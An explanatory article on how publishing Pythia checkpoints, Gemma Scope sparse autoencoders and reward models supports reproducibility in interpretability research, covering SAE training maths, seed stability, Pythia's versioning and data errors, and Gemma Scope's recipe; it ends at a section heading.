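# Releasing Trained Models, Sparse Autoencoders and Reward Models as a Remedy for Poor Reproducibility

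## What is released, and which part of a study it lets others repeat

A trained artifact is the saved output of a training run, such as the weights of a neural network. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and in interpretability, who study what happens inside those systems, often publish these artifacts with their papers. They do this partly because many of their experiments are hard to repeat. An experiment may begin with a training run that few laboratories can afford, or that fails easily in ways the paper barely describes. The later steps need the output of that run, so publishing it lets readers repeat those steps without redoing the training.

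One common artifact is the checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and its weights change slightly at every step. The final weights are enough to study what the trained model does, but finding out when it began to do it takes a series of checkpoints. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models in *Pythia*.

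A reward model scores responses. Its developers train it on human or AI preferences, typically pairs of responses with one marked as better, so that the better one scores higher. They then use the scores to train another model, the policy, or to select among its outputs. Two teams that download the same reward model can train different policies toward the same objective without collecting the preferences again.

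Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, but the individual numbers rarely mean much. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is either active or inactive on a given token, and many latents correspond to something a person can name. Publishers usually release SAEs as a suite, a set of related SAEs trained together, such as one for every layer.

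### One study in three stages

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied why a language model sometimes declines a question about an obscure person or film and sometimes makes up an answer. They suspected that the model has an internal signal for whether it recognises the name. Work of this kind has three stages: training an SAE on the model's activations, finding a latent that tracks the property being studied, and testing whether that latent affects the model's behaviour.

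Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs that *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) had released for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight language models from Google, instead of training their own. To find latents that separate known entities from unknown ones, they took more than 34,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for attributes of each, such as a birthplace or a director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each latent by the share of known entities on which it fired minus the share of unknown ones, and again with the subtraction reversed. They kept the latents whose lowest score across the four kinds of entity was highest.

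Each latent has a direction $d$ in activation space, and the test added a multiple of it to an activation, $x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$, to imitate a stronger firing of the latent. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly. Ten random latents served as the control.

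A reader with only the paper has the scoring formula, the cut-offs and the range of $\alpha$, which is enough to rebuild the search and the test with some guesswork about the prompts and which phrases count as a refusal. The published code should remove most of that guesswork. Neither the paper nor the code is much use without the SAE, because a latent's number is its position in one SAE's matrix, and a newly trained SAE would put its latents in another order and perhaps learn different ones. Once the weights are public, anyone can repeat the search and the test on the same latents, but doing so does not repeat the training.

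In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) described their training recipe in detail and released code and a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an old open model. For their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents and was trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, they released only a visualizer. Outsiders can browse its latents, but because GPT-4 is closed, they cannot add one of the SAE's directions to GPT-4's activations or retrain the SAE.

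### What an SAE computes

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for an activation, a vector of $n$ numbers. The encoder turns it into $M$ latent values, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns those back into an estimate of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

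The matrices $W$ and vectors $\mathbf{b}$ are what training learns, and $\sigma$ is an activation function that sets most of the $M$ values to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $i$, the $d$ of the steering experiment. Lieberum and colleagues train on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the latents active on the token, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. The average of that count over many tokens is the L0 that publishers report for an SAE, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

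For $\sigma$, Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU function, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to SAEs. It leaves a value $z$ alone above a threshold $\theta$ and sets it to zero below, with a separate learned threshold for every latent:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Gao and colleagues instead use TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest. Since $K$ fixes the sparsity, a TopK SAE needs no penalty term and trains on reconstruction error alone.

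A toy SAE with three latents and two-number activations shows how JumpReLU and TopK differ. Let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with no decoder bias, and suppose the encoder turns $\mathbf{x} = (2.0, 1.0)$ into the values $(1.4, 0.2, 1.0)$ before $\sigma$ acts. Keeping all three latents reconstructs $\mathbf{x}$ exactly. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 drops the second latent, so the reconstruction is $1.4\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_3 = (2.0, 0.8)$ and the squared error is 0.04. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is $0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24$, lower than the 0.30 for keeping all three. TopK with $K = 2$ also drops the second latent. On another token, the encoder gives $(0.4, 0.3, 2.0)$. JumpReLU keeps only $d_3$, while TopK also keeps $d_1$ because it must keep two latents. The average L0 over the two tokens is 1.5 for JumpReLU and 2 for TopK.

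Training such a network takes much more care than loading it, which needs only a few lines of code. The L0 penalty counts active latents, and that count does not change when a threshold shifts very slightly, so ordinary gradient descent gets no signal about where to put the threshold. Older SAEs avoided the problem with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values, but that also shrinks large values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the count and estimated the slope of the *average* loss, using only the values that land inside a small window around the threshold. They settled on a width of 0.001 after a sweep, since too narrow a window makes the estimate noisy and too wide a window biases it. Gao and colleagues had to deal with dead latents, which stop firing altogether. Up to 90% of the dictionary died in their tests without countermeasures, and 7% still died in the largest SAE with them.

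### Four aims of reproduction

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) classifies studies by what a second team reuses. Reproducibility means consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability means consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. Gundersen's *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) instead classifies studies by what the first team shared: text alone, text and code, text and data, or all three. It has no separate category for trained weights. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) describes bronze, silver and gold standards that do list the model alongside data and code. For studies that begin with a training run, it helps to separate four aims.

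| Aim | What differs from the original | What a stranger needs besides the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis on the same artifact | The people and the computer | The weights, their exact version, analysis code and prompts |
| Retrain from the same recipe | Hardware and small numerical effects | Training data and its order, training code, full configuration with the seed, compute |
| Retrain with a new seed | The random choices of the run | Data, training code, configuration, compute for several runs, a rule for matching latents |
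| Test the claim on another model | The model under study | A second model, and either an artifact for it or the means to train one |

Released weights let others rerun a study directly, provided they use the same weights. Gemma Scope contains several SAEs of different sparsity for each layer. Ferrando and colleagues used the default one on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. The circuit study *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead uses the Gemma Scope SAE with L0 closest to 100 at each of 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 latents. Readers of a paper that named only the suite would not know which SAEs to load. They may also need the revision, which identifies the exact stored version of the repository, in case the files have since changed, and the model card, the publisher's description of an artifact's contents, use and limits.

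Gundersen writes that when other people run the same program on the same hardware, the only change is who runs it. He argues that reproducing an experiment can raise trust in its result, but only a new and different experiment adds evidence for the hypothesis. That seems right, and it limits what rerunning a study with downloaded weights can establish. But someone who has the weights can also vary the experiment by swapping the prompts, choosing a stricter control or looking at the runner-up latents. Gundersen himself recommends changing one component at a time to see whether the conclusion holds.

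Retraining from the same recipe shows whether the written account is sufficient. Gemma Scope's paper gives many of the settings (learning rate, batch size, warm-up schedules, initial values) but less detail about the data. It describes the text as coming from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text, without supplying the text itself. The order of the data is also hard to reproduce, because several training jobs drew batches from shared servers at different speeds, so they did not all see the same data or see it in the same order. Lieberum and colleagues judged the gain in efficiency well worth this. Retraining is also expensive, since just storing the activations for 8 billion tokens, from one position in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, takes about 100 tebibytes.

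Biderman and colleagues planned for retraining from the start. They trained all their models on public data in a known order and published the training code and a script that rebuilds the exact batch for every step. Differences in hardware, compilers and software can still change the numerical results. Gundersen therefore counts a repeat as successful even if only the conclusion matches, though he ranks an identical outcome higher.

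Retraining an SAE with a new seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, shows whether a finding comes from the model or from one run of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and called a latent shared if it pointed in nearly the same direction as its partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between SAEs with 32,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Some of the unmatched latents had good explanations, so a latent can be easy to interpret and still not reappear with a different seed.

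Other results show more agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. The training runs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) were robust across two seeds, even though changing the seed also changed the data samples. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK ones, and that smaller dictionaries agree more than large ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and matched latents by decoder direction alone. A latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, but many latents recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Masking the unstable latents did much less harm to reconstruction and next-token prediction than masking a quarter as many stable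 ones. Together, the unstable latents also spanned much the same region of activation space from run to run, even though their individual directions differed.

This gives some reason to expect that a latent with a strong effect, like the one for unknown entities, would reappear after retraining with a new seed. The evidence is indirect, though, because Gerasimov and colleagues worked on GPT-2 and Ferrando and colleagues did not retrain anything.

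They also repeated the search and the steering on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using the suite of SAEs from *Llama Scope* (2024). The best latents were again in the middle layers, and adding the unknown-entity direction again raised refusals. Adding the known-entity direction did not lower them, so this effect, already the weaker of the two on Gemma 2 2B, did not replicate. The check was easy only because someone else had already trained a second suite.

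### Tacit knowledge

A training team's paper leaves out much of what the team knows. Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, a person can recognise a face without being able to say how. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied laboratories trying to copy a laser, later distinguished know-how that resists writing from know-how that people could write down but have not, because they keep it secret or do not realise that anyone else needs it.

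Some of what people need to know to train an SAE is easy to write down, such as the seed and the window width of 0.001, which is published. A feel for when a run is going wrong is harder to put in writing. Paulo and Belrose learned in personal communication with the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. Another group had matched latents between adjacent layers of the suite and reported good agreement, which Paulo and Belrose think likely depended on the common seed. People could use the public weights for months without knowing that the SAEs shared a seed.

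The entity study is also weaker evidence than it looks that outsiders can work from the downloads alone. Two of its four authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, helped make Gemma Scope, and the other two tested it before release, so the team could ask about anything the documentation left out.

### Three questions for every release

For each release, the relevant questions are what became repeatable, what knowledge of training users skipped without anyone recording it, and who paid. The answers can differ between parts of a single project. Google DeepMind paid to train the Gemma Scope SAEs, while Ferrando and colleagues did their analysis within MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, with money from the Long Term Future Fund and an EU-financed Spanish government fellowship.

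## Pythia: checkpoints with their training order, and a suite trained twice

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open language models, built Pythia for experiments on how models learn. Biderman and colleagues trained models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with two copies of each size. They trained one copy on the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English text that EleutherAI had gathered from 22 sources, and the other on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Each of the 16 models trained for 143,000 steps on batches of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in all. That is slightly less than one pass through the Pile and about one and a half passes through the deduplicated version, which holds 207 billion tokens.

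The 154 checkpoints of each model are the random starting weights, ten checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step. Every other suite that Biderman and colleagues surveyed had far fewer. The model with the fewest checkpoints in each suite had 30 in GPT-Neo, 8 in BLOOM and 2 in OPT.

They also kept the settings as uniform across sizes as they could, even where they expected this to make the smaller models perform worse. Otherwise, a difference between the 70M and 12B models might come from a setting rather than from size. The loss in performance was small, and the models did about as well as OPT models of the same size.

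Within each half of the suite, models of all eight sizes were trained on the same batches in the same order. With the script that rebuilds any batch, a user can look up exactly which text a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint.

### Experiments that need the order

Final weights show what a model learned but give little indication of which text it learned that from. Biderman and colleagues tested one such link by changing the text near the end of training. They took the 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models trained on deduplicated data back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, which is 7% of training, and resumed training on the same batches with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4B model they also tried going back 63 billion tokens, or 21% of training. To resume, they had to load the saved state of the training algorithm, Adam, as well as the weights,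 because Adam keeps running averages of past gradients.

They measured the effect on two tests of gender bias. In their adapted version of WinoBias, a model chooses which pronoun could refer to a person with a given occupation, and the score is the share of choices that follow the stereotype. The score fell at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. This rate also fell, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Performance on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, hardly changed.

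The two models share the first 93% of their training, which removes much of the random variation between runs. Training one model on the Pile and another on a less biased collection would have changed far more than the pronouns. The experiment still has only one resumed run per condition, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the fluctuations in CrowS-Pairs during training came from the models or from the test. The agreement across four model sizes on WinoBias is better evidence than the CrowS-Pairs results.

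Another experiment in the Pythia paper counted how often the people, places and numbers in a question had appeared in the text seen by each checkpoint. After step 65,000, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions about frequent terms, while the smaller models mostly did not.

The memorization study asked whether a model is more likely to memorize text that it sees late in training. Some of the team expected this, because the model has had less time to absorb late text into a more general representation. For every training sequence, they prompted the model with the first 32 tokens and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorized sequences in each batch of 512 and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution,

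$$P(N = n) = \frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!},$$

which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate $\lambda$. The 12B models fitted it very well, with and without deduplication. Biderman and colleagues concluded that order has little effect on memorization, so a developer cannot keep a model from memorizing sensitive text by moving that text to the beginning or the end.

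Later work with the same checkpoints found that order does leave a trace. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, wanted a way to prove that one model derives from another. They took a sample of training sequences $x^i$, each with its position $t_i$ in the training order, and computed a rank correlation between position and the log-probability that the model $\mu$ gives the sequence:

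$$\phi = \rho\big(\{\log \mu(x^i)\},\ \{t_i\}\big).$$

Because the developer shuffled the text at random, an unrelated model should show almost no correlation between the probability it gives a sequence and the sequence's place in the training order. The 6.9B model trained on deduplicated text gave higher probability to sequences it had seen later, while its counterpart, trained on the ordinary Pile in a different order, showed almost no correlation with the first model's training order. The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the samples are large. With a million sequences, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero.

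The two results are compatible. Exact recall of 32 tokens is a much cruder measure than a change in probability, and the Poisson comparison pools all the batches, so it is not sensitive to a slow drift. If a model memorized ten sequences per batch on average, and the rate climbed steadily from 9.5 to 10.5 over the run, the drift would add about 0.08 to a variance of 10, too little to see in a plot. The practical advice of Biderman and colleagues still holds, since an effect this small would not protect sensitive text, but their broader claim that order makes no difference to what a model retains does not hold.

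### The second training run

EleutherAI released early versions of the models while the project was still under way. Biderman and colleagues then decided that the settings were not uniform enough and retrained the whole suite. All the results in their paper come from the second version.

| Setting | First version (v0) | Second version (v1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per batch | 4 million for the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models, 2 million for the others | 2 million for every size |
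| Checkpoints | Evenly spaced only | The same, plus the starting weights and ten early steps |
| Attention code | Without Flash Attention | Flash Attention, which computes the same operation faster |
| Learning rate at the end of training | 10% of its starting value up to 2.8B, zero for 6.9B and 12B | 10% of its maximum for every size |

Biderman and colleagues used larger batches in v0 because they were not sure that a uniform batch of 2 million tokens would work. They had to train the first suite to learn that it would. An outside contributor added Flash Attention to their training code.

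The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. In v0, the two largest models had almost stopped changing by the end of training, while the smaller ones were still training at a tenth of their initial learning rate. Comparing late training across model sizes would therefore have mixed the effects of size and learning rate schedule.

At least one group had already published on v0. In February 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company, posted *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a study of how the models' internals change as they learn. In a note in the GreaterWrong copy, Conjecture acknowledges the inconsistent learning rates and says that, after discussions with the Pythia team, it thought they were unlikely to have materially affected its findings. This may well be right, but readers have to rely on a private conversation.

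EleutherAI also renamed the models on 20 January 2023 so that the parameter counts in their names would include the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back. The old 19M became 70M, and 13B became 12B. On 29 March a team member added a v0 tag to the page of EleutherAI's *pythia-1b-v0* (2023), and on 31 March the team overwrote the public models with the new ones. The old weights stayed online under names such as EleutherAI's *pythia 12b deduped v0*. A script that loaded a Pythia model by its ordinary name on 30 March would therefore load different weights two days later, without any error message. If a paper from that spring did not record the revision, readers may be unable to tell which weights it used.

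The second version is also inconsistent, since every model except the 1B trained in a 16-bit number format called fp16. The team switched the 1B model to another format, bf16, after loss spikes late in training ruined its fp16 run, according to a changelog that a user quoted in *Pythia-160m vs Pythia-160m-v0*, a discussion on the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

On its current page for *Pythia-70M*, EleutherAI reports no difference in benchmark performance between v0 and v1. Biderman and colleagues also reran all the analyses in their own paper, and the changes did not significantly affect the findings. This is good evidence for those findings, but much weaker evidence for interpretability results about a specific part of a model, such as a neuron, an attention head or a latent. Two models can get the same average benchmark score with different answers, and they can produce the same answers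 through different internal computations, so a finding about neuron 300 in the fifth layer of a v0 model needs a separate check on v1.

### PolyPythias

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a later release from EleutherAI and several universities, provides evidence of how much changes when only the seed changes. It adds nine runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M). With the five existing runs, that makes ten per size and about 7,000 checkpoints. The new runs use the same data, code and settings, but different seeds for the starting weights and the composition of the batches. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* page also lists six extra models at 160M. Three vary only the order of the data and three only the starting weights, so users can separate the two effects.

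At every size, the ten runs reached similar average accuracy on tests that the models could do at all, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The timing of learning was also stable, with accuracy beginning to rise around step 1,000 at all sizes. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations to recognise parts of speech, named entities and other linguistic properties also began to improve around then, and most levelled off by step 10,000. The curves for different sizes were nearly parallel, with average correlations of 0.94 or more on each of three measures.

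Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would by chance. By the end of training $\kappa$ was about 0.5. On a test with four options chosen about equally often, chance agreement is 0.25, so two runs would give the same answer to only about 62% of the questions. Agreement was actually higher around step 1,000, at about 0.7. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were then all falling back on the same wrong answers.

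Two Pythia models trained with the same recipe can have nearly the same benchmark accuracy and still disagree on more than a third of the items. The findings of a study of why a model gets a particular question right may therefore apply only to one seed.

Two of the ten 410M runs went wrong. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations below the average for that size. To find out when the problems started, van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their overall magnitude, then used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The normal runs passed through the states in order. The two bad runs entered the third state too early and never made the normal transition out of it, well before their test scores fell. The method is not yet much use as an early warning, because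 it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final result reliably. It took multiple runs to establish that the original 410M model was one of the eight normal ones, which is reassuring for the many papers that used it.

Scores on the gender-bias tests, including CrowS-Pairs, also varied widely with the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to unreliable tests than to real differences between models. This is another reason to rely on WinoBias when interpreting the pronoun experiment.

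The new runs stop at 410M parameters because of computing costs. The effect of term frequency appeared only in models with at least 2.8B parameters, and the memorization plots come from the 12B models, so PolyPythias cannot show whether either result would look the same with another seed. Van der Wal and colleagues suggested using the release to check whether particular circuits (small groups of components that carry out one task) recur across the new runs, but they did not check this themselves.

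### What outsiders found in the files

Public checkpoints and a documented training order let outsiders check the documentation. When Kuditipudi and colleagues ran their correlation test on pythia-2.8b-deduped, the model's probabilities correlated with the order of the ordinary Pile, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. EleutherAI had apparently trained the model on the wrong version of the data. The model was popular for research on training, and Kuditipudi and colleagues found the error only by accident.

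*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated post, then tested the claim by retraining. It resumed training from the starting weights on each version of the Pile and measured the distance between the resulting weights and the published ones. In the closest setup, the distance was 2.36 with the ordinary Pile and 2.63 with the deduplicated one. The ordinary Pile came closer in every comparison. In a control test on a 70M model that was not under suspicion, the deduplicated Pile came closer, as expected. The post calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. Together with the very different test of Kuditipudi and colleagues, it leaves little doubt.

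The same attempt to retrain Pythia never matched the published weights exactly, even with the correct software environment. EleutherAI's repository contained two environments, and the author learned which one was correct by asking Stella Biderman. EleutherAI had used 64 graphics processors for the 2.8B model, and the author had at most 16. With fewer processors, each has to add up the gradients of several small batches before combining them with the others. Computers round the result of each addition, so a different grouping gives a slightly different sum, and the differences grow with training. For the 70M model, with the right data, the cosine similarity between the new and the published weights was 0.9999 after 128 of the 143,000 training steps and 0.93 after 1,000.

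The post also compares v0 and v1. The v0 model trained on the ordinary Pile and the mislabelled v1 model probably had the same data, and the known changes between versions did not affect the batch size or learning rate at 2.8B. At step 1,000 their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.99. By the end it was 0.46, barely above the 0.43 between the two v0 models trained on different versions of the Pile. The author calls this an extremely noisy signal, and weights can differ a lot without behaviour differing much. Still, it is hard to see how a finding about specific weights in v0 could be assumed to hold in v1 without a new test.

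Some of the uploaded files were also wrong. In the current repository for the ordinary 2.8B model, one file format contained the same weights at every checkpoint, almost identical to the final model labelled as deduplicated. Another contained copies of that model at each step. Anyone who compared the two 2.8B models to study deduplication may have compared a model with itself. According to the post, EleutherAI was fixing the files. Users had reported smaller defects before. Ecosyste.ms' archived list, *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests*, includes reports of missing checkpoints for the 6.9B and 12B models and of steps 0 and 1 being identical at every size, all marked as closed.

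A problem with the training data took longer to surface. Developers usually put an end-of-document token between texts so that a model can learn where one stops and an unrelated one starts. The Hugging Face user pietrolesci noticed in *Sequence "packing" logic* that a small sample of EleutherAI's tokenized Pile had no such tokens. markschoene later confirmed this in *No EOD Tokens in EleutherAI/pile-deduped-pythia-preshuffled* by recording the lowest token number during a training loop, which was 2. The end-of-document token is number 0.

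A model trained on this data never receives the token as input, so the vector that represents it stays close to its random starting value. Training does lower the token's probability as an output, because it is never the correct prediction. Placing the token at the start of each prompt, as is common with other models, would therefore give Pythia an input it was never trained on. This could have no effect on the results or a large one, depending on the experiment.

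The finding concerns the published dataset and doesn't establish whether the original runs used exactly that stream of tokens. The retraining experiments suggest that they used it or something close to it. After 128 steps, a 70M model trained on the preshuffled data was at a distance of 3.9 from the published weights, compared with 5.1 for one trained on a version that still marked document boundaries.

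The retraining may have caused the 160M model's odd outputs. A user reported that the model was giving unreasonable logits, the raw scores for each possible next token before they become probabilities. The changelog quoted in *Pythia-160m vs Pythia-160m-v0* includes a remark that one of the v1 changes seemed to have affected the "dynamic range of model outputs in some cases", and that the team was investigating. Judging by the remark's place in the list, that change was apparently the move to Flash Attention. The changelog on the current Pythia-70M page still lists Flash Attention but no longer has the remark. Many interpretability methods use logits directly, for example by measuring how much the logit of the right answer drops when the experimenter switches off a component. A shift in range could affect their results even if the model's top choice, and so its benchmark score, stayed the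 same.

The maintainers have said little publicly about either problem. In the archived issue list, the report about missing tokens is open with one comment, and the one about logits is open with none. EleutherAI's page for Pythia-70M has no warning about either. A newcomer who reads the paper and the model card would miss both problems unless they also searched the discussion threads.

### Books3 and the newer open suites

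Retraining Pythia requires the Pile, and part of the Pile has become hard to obtain lawfully. One of its sources was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate library. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish group representing publishers and authors, had Books3 taken down from the archive that hosted it. EleutherAI's model card still directs readers to the Pile's official website or a community mirror, but anyone who copies or hosts the full text takes a legal risk that many universities would rather avoid.

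A user who leaves out Books3 cannot repeat the original run exactly. Van der Wal and colleagues explain that the training code shuffles documents and then packs them end to end into fixed-length sequences. Removing a single book shifts everything after it, so the later batches no longer match. EleutherAI publishes index files that specify the order for each seed of the PolyPythias runs, but users have to supply the tokenized Pile that the files index.

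People have continued to retrain Pythia models. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, the user teys7007 published a new 160M run for a 2026 paper on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. For a short period early in training, models do worse than chance at this task. The released checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, too far apart to study the dip, so the new run saved one every 50 steps. Performance was lowest at step 2,850, though the lowest point might come at a different step in the original model, which used a different seed.

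Newer suites avoid some of these difficulties. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with their training data and checkpoints, and Kuditipudi and colleagues tested three generations of them. The order of the training data is available, though not always easy to use. Kuditipudi and colleagues thank two people for help in reconstructing the data, including Pete Walsh, a lead developer of OLMo 2. OLMo 2 also offers a version of what PolyPythias does that takes less compute. At both 1B and 7B, its developers repeated the last phase of pretraining three times on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens, about 1% of the total. Comparing these runs shows how much the last phase depends on data order, but not how much it depends on the starting weights, which all three runs share.

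Olmo 3, which the institute released in November 2025, includes 7B and 32B models, with data and intermediate checkpoints for each stage of training. Much of its training text comes from web pages that their owners never openly licensed, so the data is public but still raises copyright questions. To address that problem, EleutherAI and its partners built the Common Pile (2025), a collection limited to public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained two 7B models on it, one for a trillion tokens and the other for two trillion.

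These are better starting points than Pythia for studying a reasonably capable model, or one whose data an institution can keep and share without worry. They do not replace Pythia's range of sizes, so a researcher who wants to know whether an effect appears at 160 million parameters or at 7 billion, with the training text and its order held fixed, still has good reason to use Pythia, preferably after checking that the files contain the model they are labeled as.

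## Gemma Scope: a laboratory's sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2

Unlike Pythia, which gives users a model's training history, Gemma Scope starts from finished models, since Google publishes Gemma 2's weights but not its training text. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for looking inside these models. The SAEs have more than 30 million latents in total, though Lieberum and colleagues expect many of them to overlap. They trained most of the SAEs at several levels of sparsity, so there are over 2,000 separate sets of weights.

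### Contents of the suite

Gemma 2 passes each token through a stack of layers, 26 in the 2B model and 42 in the 9B. A vector called the residual stream carries information about the token from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it twice. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then an MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both additions.

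| Model | Layers and sites | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2B base | All 26 layers, three sites each | 16,384 and 65,536 |
| 9B base | All 42 layers, three sites each | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| 27B base | Layers 10, 22 and 34, residual stream only | 131,072 |
| 9B instruction-tuned | Layers 9, 20 and 31, residual stream only | 16,384 and 131,072 |

A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to answer users. The suite also includes SAEs with about a million latents at three layers of each of the two smaller base models. At one middle layer of each, it has SAEs in a range of sizes, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, for studying how a broad latent in a small SAE splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. That brings the total to 431 SAEs. The 2B model also has transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input.

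Full coverage matters most to people who want to trace a computation. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is" and a latent for Paris is active in the residual stream at layer 20. An SAE at that layer alone shows that the information is present but not where it came from. With SAEs on every sublayer, a researcher might find that attention at layer 15 moved information about France to the last token and that the MLP at layer 17 turned it into Paris. They could then switch off the latent at layer 15 and check whether the one at layer 17 still activates. Without SAEs at layers 15 to 17, the researcher could not see these steps.

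Coverage across layers also helps with simpler work. Ferrando and colleagues could tell that the best latents for known and unknown entities were in the middle layers because they had other layers to compare. Lieberum and colleagues point out in their survey of open releases that, before Gemma Scope, outsiders could get SAEs for every layer and sublayer of GPT-2 small, but for only a few layers of more capable models such as Mistral 7B.

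### The recipe

Lieberum and colleagues first ran Gemma 2 on text in sequences of 1,024 tokens and recorded its activations for every token except the special ones that mark the start or end of a text or fill up a short sequence. They saved the activations to disk so that they could try many settings without running Gemma 2 again.

Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and tend to have related activations, so a batch of neighbours would be a poor sample of what the model does. Lieberum and colleagues broke up these runs by shuffling activations in buckets of about a million, or roughly a thousand sequences, instead of shuffling them all together.

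They then divided all activations from a site by a constant $C$, chosen to give the vectors an average squared length of 1. The raw lengths vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Without this step, a sparsity penalty that worked well at one site could be far too strong or too weak at another.

Each SAE started with random decoder directions of length 1, an encoder that was the transpose of the decoder, and every threshold at 0.001. Training used batches of 4,096 activations. The learning rate rose from $7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $7 \times 10^{-5}$ over the first 1,000 steps. The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ rose from zero to its full value over the first 10,000 steps, which was about 1% of the run for the smallest SAEs. Those SAEs trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent SAEs on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion.

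After every training step, Lieberum and colleagues rescaled each decoder direction to length 1. This practice comes from older SAEs with an L1 penalty. Without the rescaling, training could halve that penalty by halving the latent values and doubling the length of the decoder directions, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Gemma Scope's L0 penalty counts active latents, so halving their values would not reduce it.

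After training, Gemma Scope multiplied the thresholds and biases by $C$, so users can give the published SAEs raw activations without knowing $C$. Users need to know about this rescaling because normalising the activations again would make them too small, and too few latents would cross their thresholds.

### What the bandwidth does

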